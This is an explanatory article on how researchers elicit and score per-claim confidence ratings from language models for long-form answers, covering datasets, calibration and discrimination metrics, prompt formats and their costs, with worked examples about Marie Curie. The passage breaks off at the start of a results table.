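# Asking language models how confident they are in each claim of a long answer

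## What a per-claim confidence rating is and how it is scored

A per-claim confidence rating is the probability a large language model gives that one claim in its answer is true. A model's prose reads just as smoothly where the content is wrong, and an easy remedy is to prompt the model for a probability that its answer is correct. One number is enough for a short answer. A long answer, such as a biography, makes dozens of separate claims, some right and some invented, so researchers have begun to ask for a number for each claim.

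Suppose a model writes this:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She married Pierre Curie in 1895 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. She died in Paris in 1934.

Eight of the passage's ten claims are correct. The other two are wrong, because Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 and died in a sanatorium in the French Alps.

Suppose the model adds that it is 80% confident in this answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that such a number can mean either an 80% chance that the answer is entirely correct or certainty that 80% of the answer is correct. The model was overconfident on the first reading, since the answer has errors in it, but exactly right on the second. On either reading, a user can't tell from the number that the year of the chemistry prize and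 the place of death are the two things to look up.

Rating each sentence helps, but one sentence can mix true and false information. The middle sentence about Curie carries six pieces of information, one of them false, so it is unclear what score it should get. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies by the ChatGPT of the time, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. The paper therefore uses a unit smaller than a sentence. An atomic claim is a short, self-contained statement that carries one piece of information, which a checker can mark as true or false. "Marie Curie died in Paris" is one and "Marie Curie died in 1934" is another. Both use her name instead of a pronoun because a checker, or a model giving a rating, may see the claim on its own.

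### Where the labels come from

To score a rating, a researcher needs a label for the same claim. Most studies of long answers get their labels with some version of Min and colleagues' method. In their study, annotators broke each answer into claims, starting from a first attempt by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Other annotators looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The work cost about $4 an answer. When two people labelled the same answer, they agreed 88 to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written it.

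At that price, labeling thousands of answers by hand is too expensive, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, and later studies mostly use methods based on it. A language model splits the answer into claims, a search step fetches passages, and a language model judges whether the passages support each claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses GPT-4o for both splitting and checking, with evidence from Wikipedia and Google.

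The label records whether a chosen source supports the claim, and researchers then treat supported claims as true. Min and colleagues set out three assumptions behind this step: nobody could dispute whether the source supports the claim, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates all three. Under equal weighting, a wrong year affects a score as much as a wrong profession. Opinions break the first assumption, so Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, sort claims into true, false and subjective and drop the subjective ones. Some labels are also simply wrong, which shifts every score calculated from them.

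Four sets of questions recur in this literature.

| Dataset | What the model writes about | Size | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from FActScore ("Bios") | People with Wikipedia pages, from famous to obscure | 183 people with human labels; 500 in the set for automatic labelling | Wikipedia |
| LongFact | Questions across 38 topics | 1,140 questions | Google Search |
| WildHallucinations ("WildHallu") | People, places, products, software and other things that chatbot users had mentioned | 7,917 names | Web pages from the top ten Google results |
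| Long-form PopQA | People, cities, films, companies | 100 names in the sample that Jiang and colleagues drew | Wikipedia |

Writing biographies is the oldest and most common task. Min and colleagues chose it because biographies consist mostly of specific, checkable facts, and because asking about more obscure people makes the task harder in a controlled way. The share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

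LongFact came with its own checker, SAFE, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as splitting an answer into individual facts and looking each one up with a search engine. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search and found little change in the results.

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) built *WildHallucinations* from names found in a million real conversations between users and chatbots. Because 52% of those names have no Wikipedia page, they collected web pages as evidence. The answers they gathered from 15 models averaged between 22 and 45 claims each.

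PopQA began as a set of short questions. Jiang and colleagues turned it into a long-form test by asking for a paragraph of facts about each subject. They left out subjects whose Wikipedia page was missing or very short.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer set of 400 questions on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

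### Calibration and discrimination

Ratings can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of claims at that confidence that are true. If a model rates a thousand claims at 0.7 and about seven hundred are true, it is calibrated at 0.7. A reader who takes "90%" at face value relies on calibration. Discrimination is how well the ratings rank true claims above false ones, which matters when an editor has time to check only the five lowest-rated claims.

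Claim $i$ has a rating $p_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. There are $N$ claims in all. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the three usual measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the share of true claims, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average rating, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and it averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bin:

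$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between rating and label, and again lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Draw one true claim and one false claim at random. AUROC is the chance that the true one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

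$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+}=p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the rating of the true claim and $p^{-}$ that of the false one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win by betting on the claim with the higher rating. You would win half the time by guessing and every time with a perfect ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense leave the term for ties out of the formula. This makes no difference with continuous scores, but it matters a good deal when a model gives many claims the same round number, as it may when stating its confidence.

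### Two raters, ten claims

Two hypothetical raters assess the ten claims about Curie. Rater A gives every claim a confidence of 0.8. Rater B gives 0.95 to each of the eight true claims and 0.75 to each of the two false ones.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the 8 true claims | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Rating of the 2 false claims | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1145 |
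| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A's ratings all land in one bin, where the average rating is 0.8 and the share of true claims is 0.8, so the ECE is zero. Every true claim ties with every false claim, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

B's ratings fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 80% of the claims and is off by 0.05, and the lower bin holds 20% and is off by 0.75, so the weighted average error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.19. In all 16 pairs of a true and a false claim, the true claim has the higher rating. The Brier score is (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.75²) / 10 = 0.1145, and nearly all of it comes from the two false claims.

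Judged by ECE alone, A would look better than B, because A is perfectly calibrated even though it is useless for finding errors, and B is miscalibrated even though it finds every error. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ECE can be zero when the ranking is no better than chance, and reports both measures for that reason. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a model that is right half the time. If the model gives every output a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is 0. If it gives every correct output 0.75 and every incorrect one 0.25, the ratings separate them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25.

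B still has a defect. It "finds every error" in the sense that some cut-off separates the true claims from the false ones, and here any cut-off between 0.75 and 0.95 works. A reader who doesn't know this and trusts every claim rated above 0.7 accepts both false claims. But this defect is easier to repair than A's. With labels for a sample of B's earlier ratings, one could learn that a 0.75 from B means "probably false" and adjust the ratings accordingly. This adjustment keeps the ratings in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. No similar adjustment would help A, because its ratings contain no information about which claims are false.

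Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment because it ignores the ratings' actual values. Jiang and colleagues deliberately leave out calibration because they want to delete doubtful claims from an answer, which requires only the order of the ratings. Their view seems stronger for ratings of single claims, at least where somebody can collect labels to recalibrate the ratings. Calibration matters just as much where readers see the raw percentages.

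The Brier score reflects both properties. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a rater gets the best expected score by stating its true probabilities. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, and here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both raters. Resolution measures how well a rater sorts claims into groups with different shares of truth, and it is subtracted from the score. A has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. B has a calibration error of 0.1145 and the maximum resolution of 0.16, so it scores 0.1145 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.1145. B's score is better because it is lower, but the score alone does not show that B is worse calibrated than A and better at separating true claims from false ones.

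ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The value of 0.19 assumes that ratings of 0.75 and 0.95 fall in different bins, as they do with the common choice of ten equal-width bins. With three equal-width bins, both ratings fall in the top bin, where the average rating is 0.91 and the truth rate is 0.8, so B's ECE drops to 0.11 although no rating has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

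Comparing ECE or Brier scores across datasets can mislead, because both depend on the share of claims that are true. Consider a rater that gives every claim 0.9. In the human labels of Min and colleagues, about 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies were supported, so this rater's ECE would be about 0.32. Zhao and colleagues found about 89% for a later GPT-3.5 on WildHallucinations, where the same rater's ECE would be about 0.01. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both datasets, so a low calibration error on an easy dataset is weak evidence that a model can tell what it knows. Similarly, a rater that always states the true average gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the claims are true and 0.09 when 90% are. A Brier score of 0.12 is therefore good on the first dataset but worse than a constant rating on the second.

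When false claims are rare, a ranking can have a high AUROC even though most of the claims it flags are true. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve for false claims, which reflects how many of the flagged claims are false. Ten claims are enough for a worked example but far too few for a real evaluation with any of these measures. Jiang and colleagues' comparisons use more than 2,000 claims per setting on average.

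### Scoring sentences and whole answers

Some researchers use whole sentences as the unit so that they don't have to split them into claims. A strict checker then fails a sentence if any detail in it is wrong. Only the first of the three sentences about Curie would pass, so 80% of the claims in that answer are true but only 33% of the sentences. In the answers that Bouchard and colleagues collected from five models, the checker passed 65 to 79% of the claims, depending on model and dataset, but only 35 to 58% of the sentences. Sentence and claim figures are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same text.

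The other option is to grade each sentence on a range. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to score each sentence's factuality between 0 and 1, given evidence. The Brier score can be used unchanged. ECE needs an adjustment, so *LoVeC* uses ECE-M, a variant by Huang and colleagues that computes a calibration error for each level of correctness and weights the levels by how often they occur. AUROC no longer works because it requires each item to be labeled either true or false.

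In its place Zhang and colleagues report Spearman correlation. It ranks the sentences once by rating and once by factuality and measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. Without ties the formula is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of sentence $i$ and $n$ is the number of sentences. Say the three sentences about Curie have factuality 1, 0.83 and 0.5, the shares of their claims that are true. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 1. So do ratings of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, which are far too high for the last sentence: like AUROC, the measure ignores everything but order. Swap the first two ratings and it falls to 0.5. Note that the scales differ. An AUROC of 0.5 is guesswork, while a Spearman correlation of 0.5 is a fair degree of agreement.

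*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* defines calibration for whole answers as well as for individual claims. Answer-level calibration, which it calls macro calibration, compares one confidence score for the response with the share of the response's claims that are true. Claim-level (or atomic) calibration requires that a fraction β of the claims rated β are true, for every value of β. The paper averages the claim ratings to get an answer-level score.

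Averaging the ratings in an answer can hide errors in the individual ratings. Suppose Rater C gives 1.0 to the two false claims about Curie and 0.75 to the eight true ones. The average is 0.8, which matches the answer's factuality exactly, so C is perfect at the answer level. At the claim level, C's ECE is 0.4 and its AUROC is 0, because every false claim is rated above every true one. The square of an average error is never larger than the average of the squared errors, so for answers with equal numbers of claims, the answer-level Brier score cannot exceed the claim-level one. When a study finds models better calibrated on answers than on claims, part of the difference therefore comes from averaging, regardless of what the models knew. Answer-level scores are still the right tool for deciding whether to keep an answer or pass the question to a stronger model, but they cannot show which claims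 are wrong.

### P(True) and sampling agreement

A model gives a stated rating of 0.8 by writing "0.8" or "80%". Most experiments on stated ratings compare them with at least one of two other kinds of confidence score from the same model.

P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the word "True" as the next token when a researcher shows it a claim and asks whether the claim is true or false. The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The model doesn't have to produce a number, so P(True) tests its judgement of the claim without testing its skill with percentages. Researchers can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so Jiang and colleagues instead ask the same true-or-false question many times and count the answers.

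Sampling agreement does not ask the model about its confidence at all. The researcher has the model answer the original request again, several times and with some randomness, and counts how many of the fresh answers support the claim. For $N$ fresh answers $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and a claim $c$,

$$\mathrm{agreement}(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,r_j\ \text{supports}\ c\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer supports the claim and 0 if not. The idea behind it, as *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) explains, is that facts a model has learned tend to recur from one sample to the next, while invented ones diverge and may contradict each other. If four of five new biographies put Curie's death in Paris, the claim scores 0.8. That would be a high score for a false claim, and it is the method's main weakness: an error that the model repeats reliably looks like knowledge.

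Omissions can have the opposite effect and make the score too low, since a new biography may leave out the wedding year for lack of room. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* therefore tries a second formula that counts only the answers that support or contradict the claim. If 6 of 20 samples support a claim, 2 contradict it and 12 don't mention it, the first formula gives 6/20 = 0.30 and the second gives 6/8 = 0.75.

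Sampling also takes more computation than asking for a rating. The studies here draw between 5 and 20 extra answers for each question and check every claim against each of them, while a stated rating takes a few tokens or one more request. Five samples allow only six possible agreement scores, so ties are common. Jiang and colleagues try to break them by adding the model's stated rating to the agreement score.

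## The prompts and what each lets the model see

A model can rate its claims while it writes them, while it splits a finished answer into claims, or afterwards. The published prompts differ in wording, and they also differ in how much text the model has in front of it when it produces the number. To compare them, take a version of the Curie answer in which only the year of the chemistry prize is wrong:

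> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She married Pierre Curie in 1895 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. She died in France in 1934.

Nine of the ten claims are now true. The false one is number eight, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912".

Let $x$ be the user's request, $a$ the whole answer, $s_i$ its $i$-th sentence, $c_i$ its $i$-th claim and $p_i$ the model's rating of $c_i$. In each format, the model has to estimate some version of $\Pr(c_i \text{ true} \mid \dots)$, where the part after the bar is the text the model can read when it gives the rating. A $c_i$ after the bar means that the model can read the claim, not that the claim is assumed to be true. The notation omits what the model learned in training because that is the same in every case.

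### Scores written with the answer

Zhang and colleagues put an instruction ahead of the user's question. It tells the model to end every sentence with a whole number from 0 to 10 for "how certain you are that the sentence is factually correct". A 0 means likely incorrect and a 10 very likely correct. The number goes between an opening and a closing tag so that a program can find it. With brackets in place of the tags, and with invented scores (as in all the examples below), the result might look like this:

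> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. [10] She married Pierre Curie in 1895 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. [7] She died in France in 1934. [9]

When the model writes the 7, it can read the request, the first sentence with its score, and the second sentence. It hasn't written the third sentence yet. If that sentence had mentioned "her 1911 prize", the contradiction would have come too late to lower the 7.

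Small models often fail to produce this format when prompted. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, so they first trained both on correctly tagged answers. Their main results therefore come from models already trained to use the format rather than models that were only prompted.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use a similar layout, with a two-digit decimal after each sentence, and they too had to train their models to produce it. They mainly want the score to match how consistently the model repeats the sentence's content across fresh samples, and during training they count a score as faithful if it is within 0.10 of that consistency. If 19 of 20 fresh answers repeat the whole middle sentence, including the wrong year, a score of 0.95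 would be faithful but badly wrong as a probability that the sentence is true. Their reward also includes calibration against the facts as a secondary term.

A model can also skip the prose. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash write exactly five atomic claims about a person, each with its own confidence, in a single response. For Curie, part of the list might be:

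> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw: 0.99
> Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912: 0.80

The stated target is $\Pr(c_i \text{ true} \mid x, c_i)$, but the model can also read the claims and scores higher up in its own list. This format needs no training and no separate step to split the answer into claims, but fixing the number of claims changes what the model writes. The Curie answer has ten claims, so a model limited to five can leave out the prize years. The error then disappears from the data even though the ratings are no better.

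In *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the model first reasons about what it knows, then lists claims with confidences between 0 and 1. When it rates a claim, it can read the request, its own reasoning and the earlier part of the list. A separate prompt then turns the list into a readable answer, leaving out claims below a chosen threshold and printing the scores beside the rest. If the model gave the 1912 claim 0.3 and the threshold were 0.5, the answer would omit the wrong year. This format also required training. Liu and Wang got their first examples by showing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handwritten demonstrations and discarding outputs that broke the structure.

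### Scores given while splitting the answer

In the formats that remain, the model finishes its answer before anyone asks about confidence. The cheapest of them adds the rating to a step that most pipelines need anyway, the splitting into claims. Jiang and colleagues adapted their prompt for this from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), a paper on deleting doubtful claims until the rest meets a target for correctness. The prompt asks for "the smallest possible standalone self-contained facts" in a paragraph, without repetition, and for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each. The reply has one line per claim:

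> claim: Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912, gpt-confidence: 0.8

Here the model can read the whole answer, including everything after the claim, plus the claims it has already extracted and scored. The template has no slot for the user's request.

Jiang and colleagues call this method "in-line verbalized confidence" because each score comes straight after its claim. Zhang and colleagues use "inline" for scores that the model writes along with the answer. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the answer is complete before any claim is scored, whereas a model that scores claims as it writes hasn't yet written the rest of the answer. Jiang and colleagues' results therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence about scores written with the answer. It is safer to keep "inline" for those scores and to call Jiang and colleagues' method "rating during extraction".

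### Ratings in a separate request

Once the claims are listed, another prompt can ask the model to rate them all at once. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this method. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims, then receives the full list in one prompt and scores every claim. In the paper's notation, confidence is conditional on the original request and the answer, but the model also sees the other claims. It can therefore compare the year of the physics prize with the year of the chemistry prize, or notice that two claims conflict.

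Goren and colleagues then have the model write increasingly vague versions of each low-rated claim and rate those as well. For the chemistry prize, these might be "in the early 1910s" and "after 1903". Each version is logically implied by the one before it, so it must be at least as likely to be true. If the model gives a vaguer version a lower rating, its ratings are inconsistent.

The joint format also works for mathematics. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), the prompt contains a problem, a numbered list of claims from a solution, and links showing which claims depend on others. The model replies with a list of claim numbers and scores. For the Curie example, an entry might be "id 8, score 0.6". Under the instructions, the model should give each claim an "independent" score and use the links "only as context". It's unclear how far a model can do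 this when it sees all the claims together.

The alternative is to send each claim in its own request. Jiang and colleagues' post-hoc prompt gives the model the name of the subject, one claim and six phrases with percentages attached, from "No chance (0%)" through "Fairly possible (60%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". The model returns only the phrase it chooses. For the 1912 claim, that might be "Very good chance", which counts as 0.8. The prompt leaves out the user's request, the answer and the other claims. As published, it introduces the claim as possible information about a person, which suits biographies but not the films and cities in PopQA.

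Jiang and colleagues modelled this prompt on *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, which dealt with short trivia and science questions. That paper compared asking for confidence in the same response as the answer with asking in a second round of the conversation. In the second round, the model can still see the question and the answer. Jiang and colleagues' version for long answers removes both, so prompts labelled "post-hoc" can differ in what the model can read.

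Tian and colleagues also had models give two or four guesses first and rate them all in the next round. A model asked for the year of Curie's chemistry prize might then see 1911 among its guesses when it rates 1912. None of the prompts for long answers in these studies shows the model an alternative version of a claim in this way.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* contains three prompts for single claims. The first gives the model a topic and a statement and asks for a confidence from 0 to 10, enclosed in dollar signs. A reply to the 1912 claim might be 8. The second gives only the statement and asks for "True" or "False", and the score is P(True), say 0.64. The third adds the topic to the true-or-false question to help the model work out what the statement refers to, but includes the instruction "Do not use the topic to evaluate the statement". The paper describes this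 added context as either the passage the claim came from or the prompt that produced the answer, and a passage would give the model far more information than a topic.

This matters most for names that several people share. One answer by GPT-4 in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* covers four men called John Estes: a blues guitarist, a politician, a footballer and a screenwriter. Nobody can judge the claim "John Estes was born in 1919" without knowing which of them it refers to. Showing the model the topic "John Estes" wouldn't help, but showing it the passage would. However, as *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* points out, rating a claim alone prevents the other claims from influencing the judgement.

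Whole sentences need context more often than claims do, because their pronouns haven't been replaced with names. For example, "She died in France in 1934" is true of Marie Curie, but the model needs context to know that "she" means her. So when Zhang and colleagues ask for a separate rating of a finished sentence, they include the full paragraph and tell the model to rely on world knowledge beyond the paragraph.

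### Iterative tagging

Zhang and colleagues designed iterative tagging for text that nobody may change. A base model writes an answer without scores. The rater then goes through it one sentence at a time, with the request, the earlier sentences and its own earlier scores in view, and gives the current sentence a number from 0 to 10. With the Curie answer, it might give the first sentence a 10, then read that 10 together with the second sentence and give a 6, and so on. The quantity is

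$$\Pr(s_i \text{ true} \mid x, s_1, p_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, p_{i-1}, s_i)$$

This expression is the same as for an inline tag, but the sentences come from a different source. A model that tags as it writes could raise its score by writing only safe statements. In iterative tagging, every rater scores the same sentences, so a difference in the results comes from the ratings. However, the rater can't see the rest of the answer, even though it already exists.

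Zhang and colleagues' trained models did worse when they couldn't see the scores they had already given, though one might expect a high first score to pull the later ones up.

The table puts the formats side by side. In it, $z$ is the model's reasoning and $t$ the topic.

| Format | Text the model can read | Probability requested | Possible reply for the 1912 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline tag (Zhang and colleagues) | Request, text so far, earlier scores | $\Pr(s_i \mid x, s_1, p_1, \dots, s_i)$ | 7, for the whole sentence |
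| Fixed number of claims (Meyer and colleagues) | Request, earlier claims and scores | $\Pr(c_i \mid x, c_1, p_1, \dots, c_i)$ | 0.80 |
| Claims before prose (Liu and Wang) | Request, reasoning, earlier claims and scores | $\Pr(c_i \mid x, z, c_1, p_1, \dots, c_i)$ | 0.3 |
| Rating during extraction (Jiang and colleagues) | Whole answer, earlier claims and scores | $\Pr(c_i \mid a, c_1, p_1, \dots, c_i)$ | 0.8 |
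| Post-hoc, all claims together (Goren and colleagues) | Request, whole answer, all claims, earlier scores | $\Pr(c_i \mid x, a, c_1, \dots, c_n, p_1, \dots, p_{i-1})$ | 0.6 |
| Post-hoc, one claim with its subject or topic (Jiang and colleagues; *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*) | Subject or topic, claim | $\Pr(c_i \mid t, c_i)$ | "Very good chance", or 8 |
| True or false, claim alone (*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*) | Claim | $\Pr(c_i \mid c_i)$ | 0.64 for "True" |
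| True or false with context (*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*) | Topic or passage, claim | $\Pr(c_i \mid t, c_i)$ or $\Pr(c_i \mid a, c_i)$ | 0.55 for "True" |
| Iterative tagging (Zhang and colleagues) | Request, fixed text so far, earlier scores | $\Pr(s_i \mid x, s_1, p_1, \dots, s_i)$ | 6, for the whole sentence |

### What a zero means

The formulas assume that the model uses its scale as a probability of truth, with 0 for certainly false, but not all the prompts define it that way. Zhang and colleagues' prompt fits, since 0 means likely incorrect, and so do Jiang and colleagues' six phrases, which start at "no chance". But their extraction prompt reserves 0 for claims that are "very obscure or difficult for anyone to know", such as the birthdays of little-known people, and 1 for obvious facts like the earth being round. That scale has no natural place for a false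 claim about a well-known subject. The 1912 claim should score fairly high on it, because Curie's prizes are famous and a wrong date doesn't make them obscure.

The 0-to-10 prompt in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* has a different problem, because it defines 0 as "not confident at all whether the statement is true". A model that has no evidence either way could reasonably answer 0, even though the probability that the claim is true might be 0.5. If half of many such claims are true, treating those 0s as probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.5, while a probability of 0.5 for each claim would give 0.25, so the model would look badly calibrated because it followed the instructions.

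The mathematics prompt defines the bottom of the scale most clearly. It reserves very low scores for claims that are clearly wrong and middle scores for those that are uncertain or incomplete. When a study reports poor calibration for one of the other prompts, some of the error may come from how that prompt defines the scale.

### One score for a sentence, or one for each claim

An inline tag usually covers a sentence, which is fully correct only if every claim in it is correct. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which estimates confidence in the work of AI agents, similarly splits a claim into independent parts, and the claim is true exactly when all of its parts are, so its probability is the product of theirs.

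Goren and colleagues' example, "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", makes claims about nationality, profession and date of birth. If a model has a confidence of 0.9 in each, and the three are independent, the probability that the sentence is fully correct is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

So a tag of 7 on the sentence and ratings of 0.9 on its claims can reflect the same beliefs. The middle sentence about Curie has six claims, and if each is rated 0.9, the product drops to 0.53. Long sentences should therefore get lower tags than short ones, even when the model is equally sure of every detail.

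Real claims are rarely independent. The claim that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912 implies that she won the chemistry prize, and a model that has confused two people will get several facts wrong together. If a sentence contains three claims, each with a 0.9 probability of being correct, the probability that the whole sentence is correct can be anywhere from 0.7, if the errors never coincide, to 0.9, if they always do. Multiplying the three probabilities as if the claims were independent gives 0.729, which is near the bottom of that range, so the sentence's confidence tag should be higher when errors cluster.

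A sentence score, like a score for a whole answer, can also be read as the share of claims that are correct. If each of three claims has a 0.9 chance of being correct, the expected share is 0.9, whether or not the claims are independent. Zhang and colleagues' prompt asks how certain the model is that the sentence is correct, which suggests a probability that the whole sentence is correct. Their checker scores the share instead. They instruct GPT-4o to give 7 to 9 to a sentence that is mostly right with minor issues, and 4 to 6 to a mixture of right and wrong.

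Suppose a model is certain that the year 1912 is wrong and that everything else in the middle sentence is right. If it takes the prompt literally, it should write 0. The checker might give the sentence an 8, which would make the model's squared error 0.8² = 0.64, out of a maximum of 1. Training against the checker's scores teaches a model to use the second reading. An untrained model has only the prompt, so part of its measured error may come from misunderstanding the question.

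A sentence tag also can't show which claim is wrong, and neither can a score for a whole answer. Claims rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give about the same tag as claims rated 1, 1 and 0.73. Rating each claim separately also makes it possible to remove less text. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* gives the example of a sentence that says Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th president. Deleting only the birthplace keeps the true claim about his presidency, which would be lost if the whole sentence were deleted.

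Tagging whole sentences avoids the step of splitting the answer into claims. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues give similar further reasons for doing it: people find sentences easier to read than lists of fragments, and the scores fit the way the text is already divided. Bouchard and colleagues generally found that scoring claims worked better than scoring sentences, but they compared sampling methods, not stated ratings.

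### How many requests each format needs

Take an answer with 30 claims in ten sentences. Inline tags arrive with the answer, so one request is enough. The other procedures need more:

| Procedure | Requests |
|---|---|
| Write with inline tags | 1 |
| Write, then split and rate in one step | 2 |
| Write, split, rate all claims together | 3 |
| Write, then tag ten sentences iteratively | 11 |
| Write, split, rate each claim singly | 32 |
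| Write, split, ask "true or false?" ten times per claim | 302 |

The total of 32 requests includes one to get the answer, one to split it into claims and 30 to rate the claims. The last row shows Jiang and colleagues' substitute for P(True), which repeats the question ten times for each claim. If the token probabilities are visible, one request per claim is enough, and the total is again 32.

If someone has to split the answer anyway, to check the claims or delete some of them, only the rating adds overhead. Jiang and colleagues describe that overhead as negligible when the model rates the claims during extraction. Rating the list together adds one request, and rating the claims one at a time adds 30.

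The number of requests is only a rough guide to how much text the model must process and how long the ratings take. A true-or-false question about a bare claim is a few dozen words long, but if each question includes a 400-word answer as context, the model processes 12,000 words of context to rate 30 claims. Single ratings don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time, while iterative tagging has to wait for each score before going on to the next sentence.

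Ratings were faster than sampling in measured comparisons, but by different margins. Zhang and colleagues' inline tags were 20 times faster than LUQ, which compares an answer with fresh samples, in a test on one graphics processor with Gemma-2-9B-It and 792 subjects from WildHallucinations. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, rating claims one by one took 30 minutes for 500 answers, while measuring agreement among 20 samples took 1.3 hours. Rating was only about two and a half times faster there because asking about each claim separately took up much of the time saved.

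Goren and colleagues collect the model's ratings for all the claims in one request, which is more efficient than sending them separately. When they check claims against Wikipedia, however, they give each one its own run, because they think sharing evidence and reasoning among several claims can make the verdicts worse. Rating claims together could have the same problem.

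## Experiments that rate the claims of a finished answer

Most of the direct evidence on per-claim confidence comes from experiments in which a model writes an answer, a language model splits it into claims, and several methods score the same list. Because every method is tested on the same claims and labels, none can do better just by having easier text to judge. These experiments can't show how a model rates claims while it is writing. Having to rate each statement might change what the model writes, and detecting that requires a comparison with inline tags, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

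### Seven open models and five kinds of score

The most comprehensive study of this type is *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, which first appeared in 2024 and was published in a conference volume in December 2025. It covers seven open models, which are Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters, or 8B and 70B), Mistral (7B and 8x7B) and Qwen2 (7B, 57B and 72B). Each model wrote answers for three datasets (biographies, LongFact and WildHallucinations) and then scored its own claims in five ways. The first score was a rating from 0 to 10. The next two were P(True), the probability the model gave to the claim being true, measured once with the claim alone and once with added context. The last two were the share of 20 new answers that supported the claim, and the same share counting only the answers that mentioned the claim.

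The table shows three of these scores for the smallest model in each family. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, both converted from the paper's percentages to the 0-to-1 scale.

| Model | Dataset | Stated rating | P(True) with context | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
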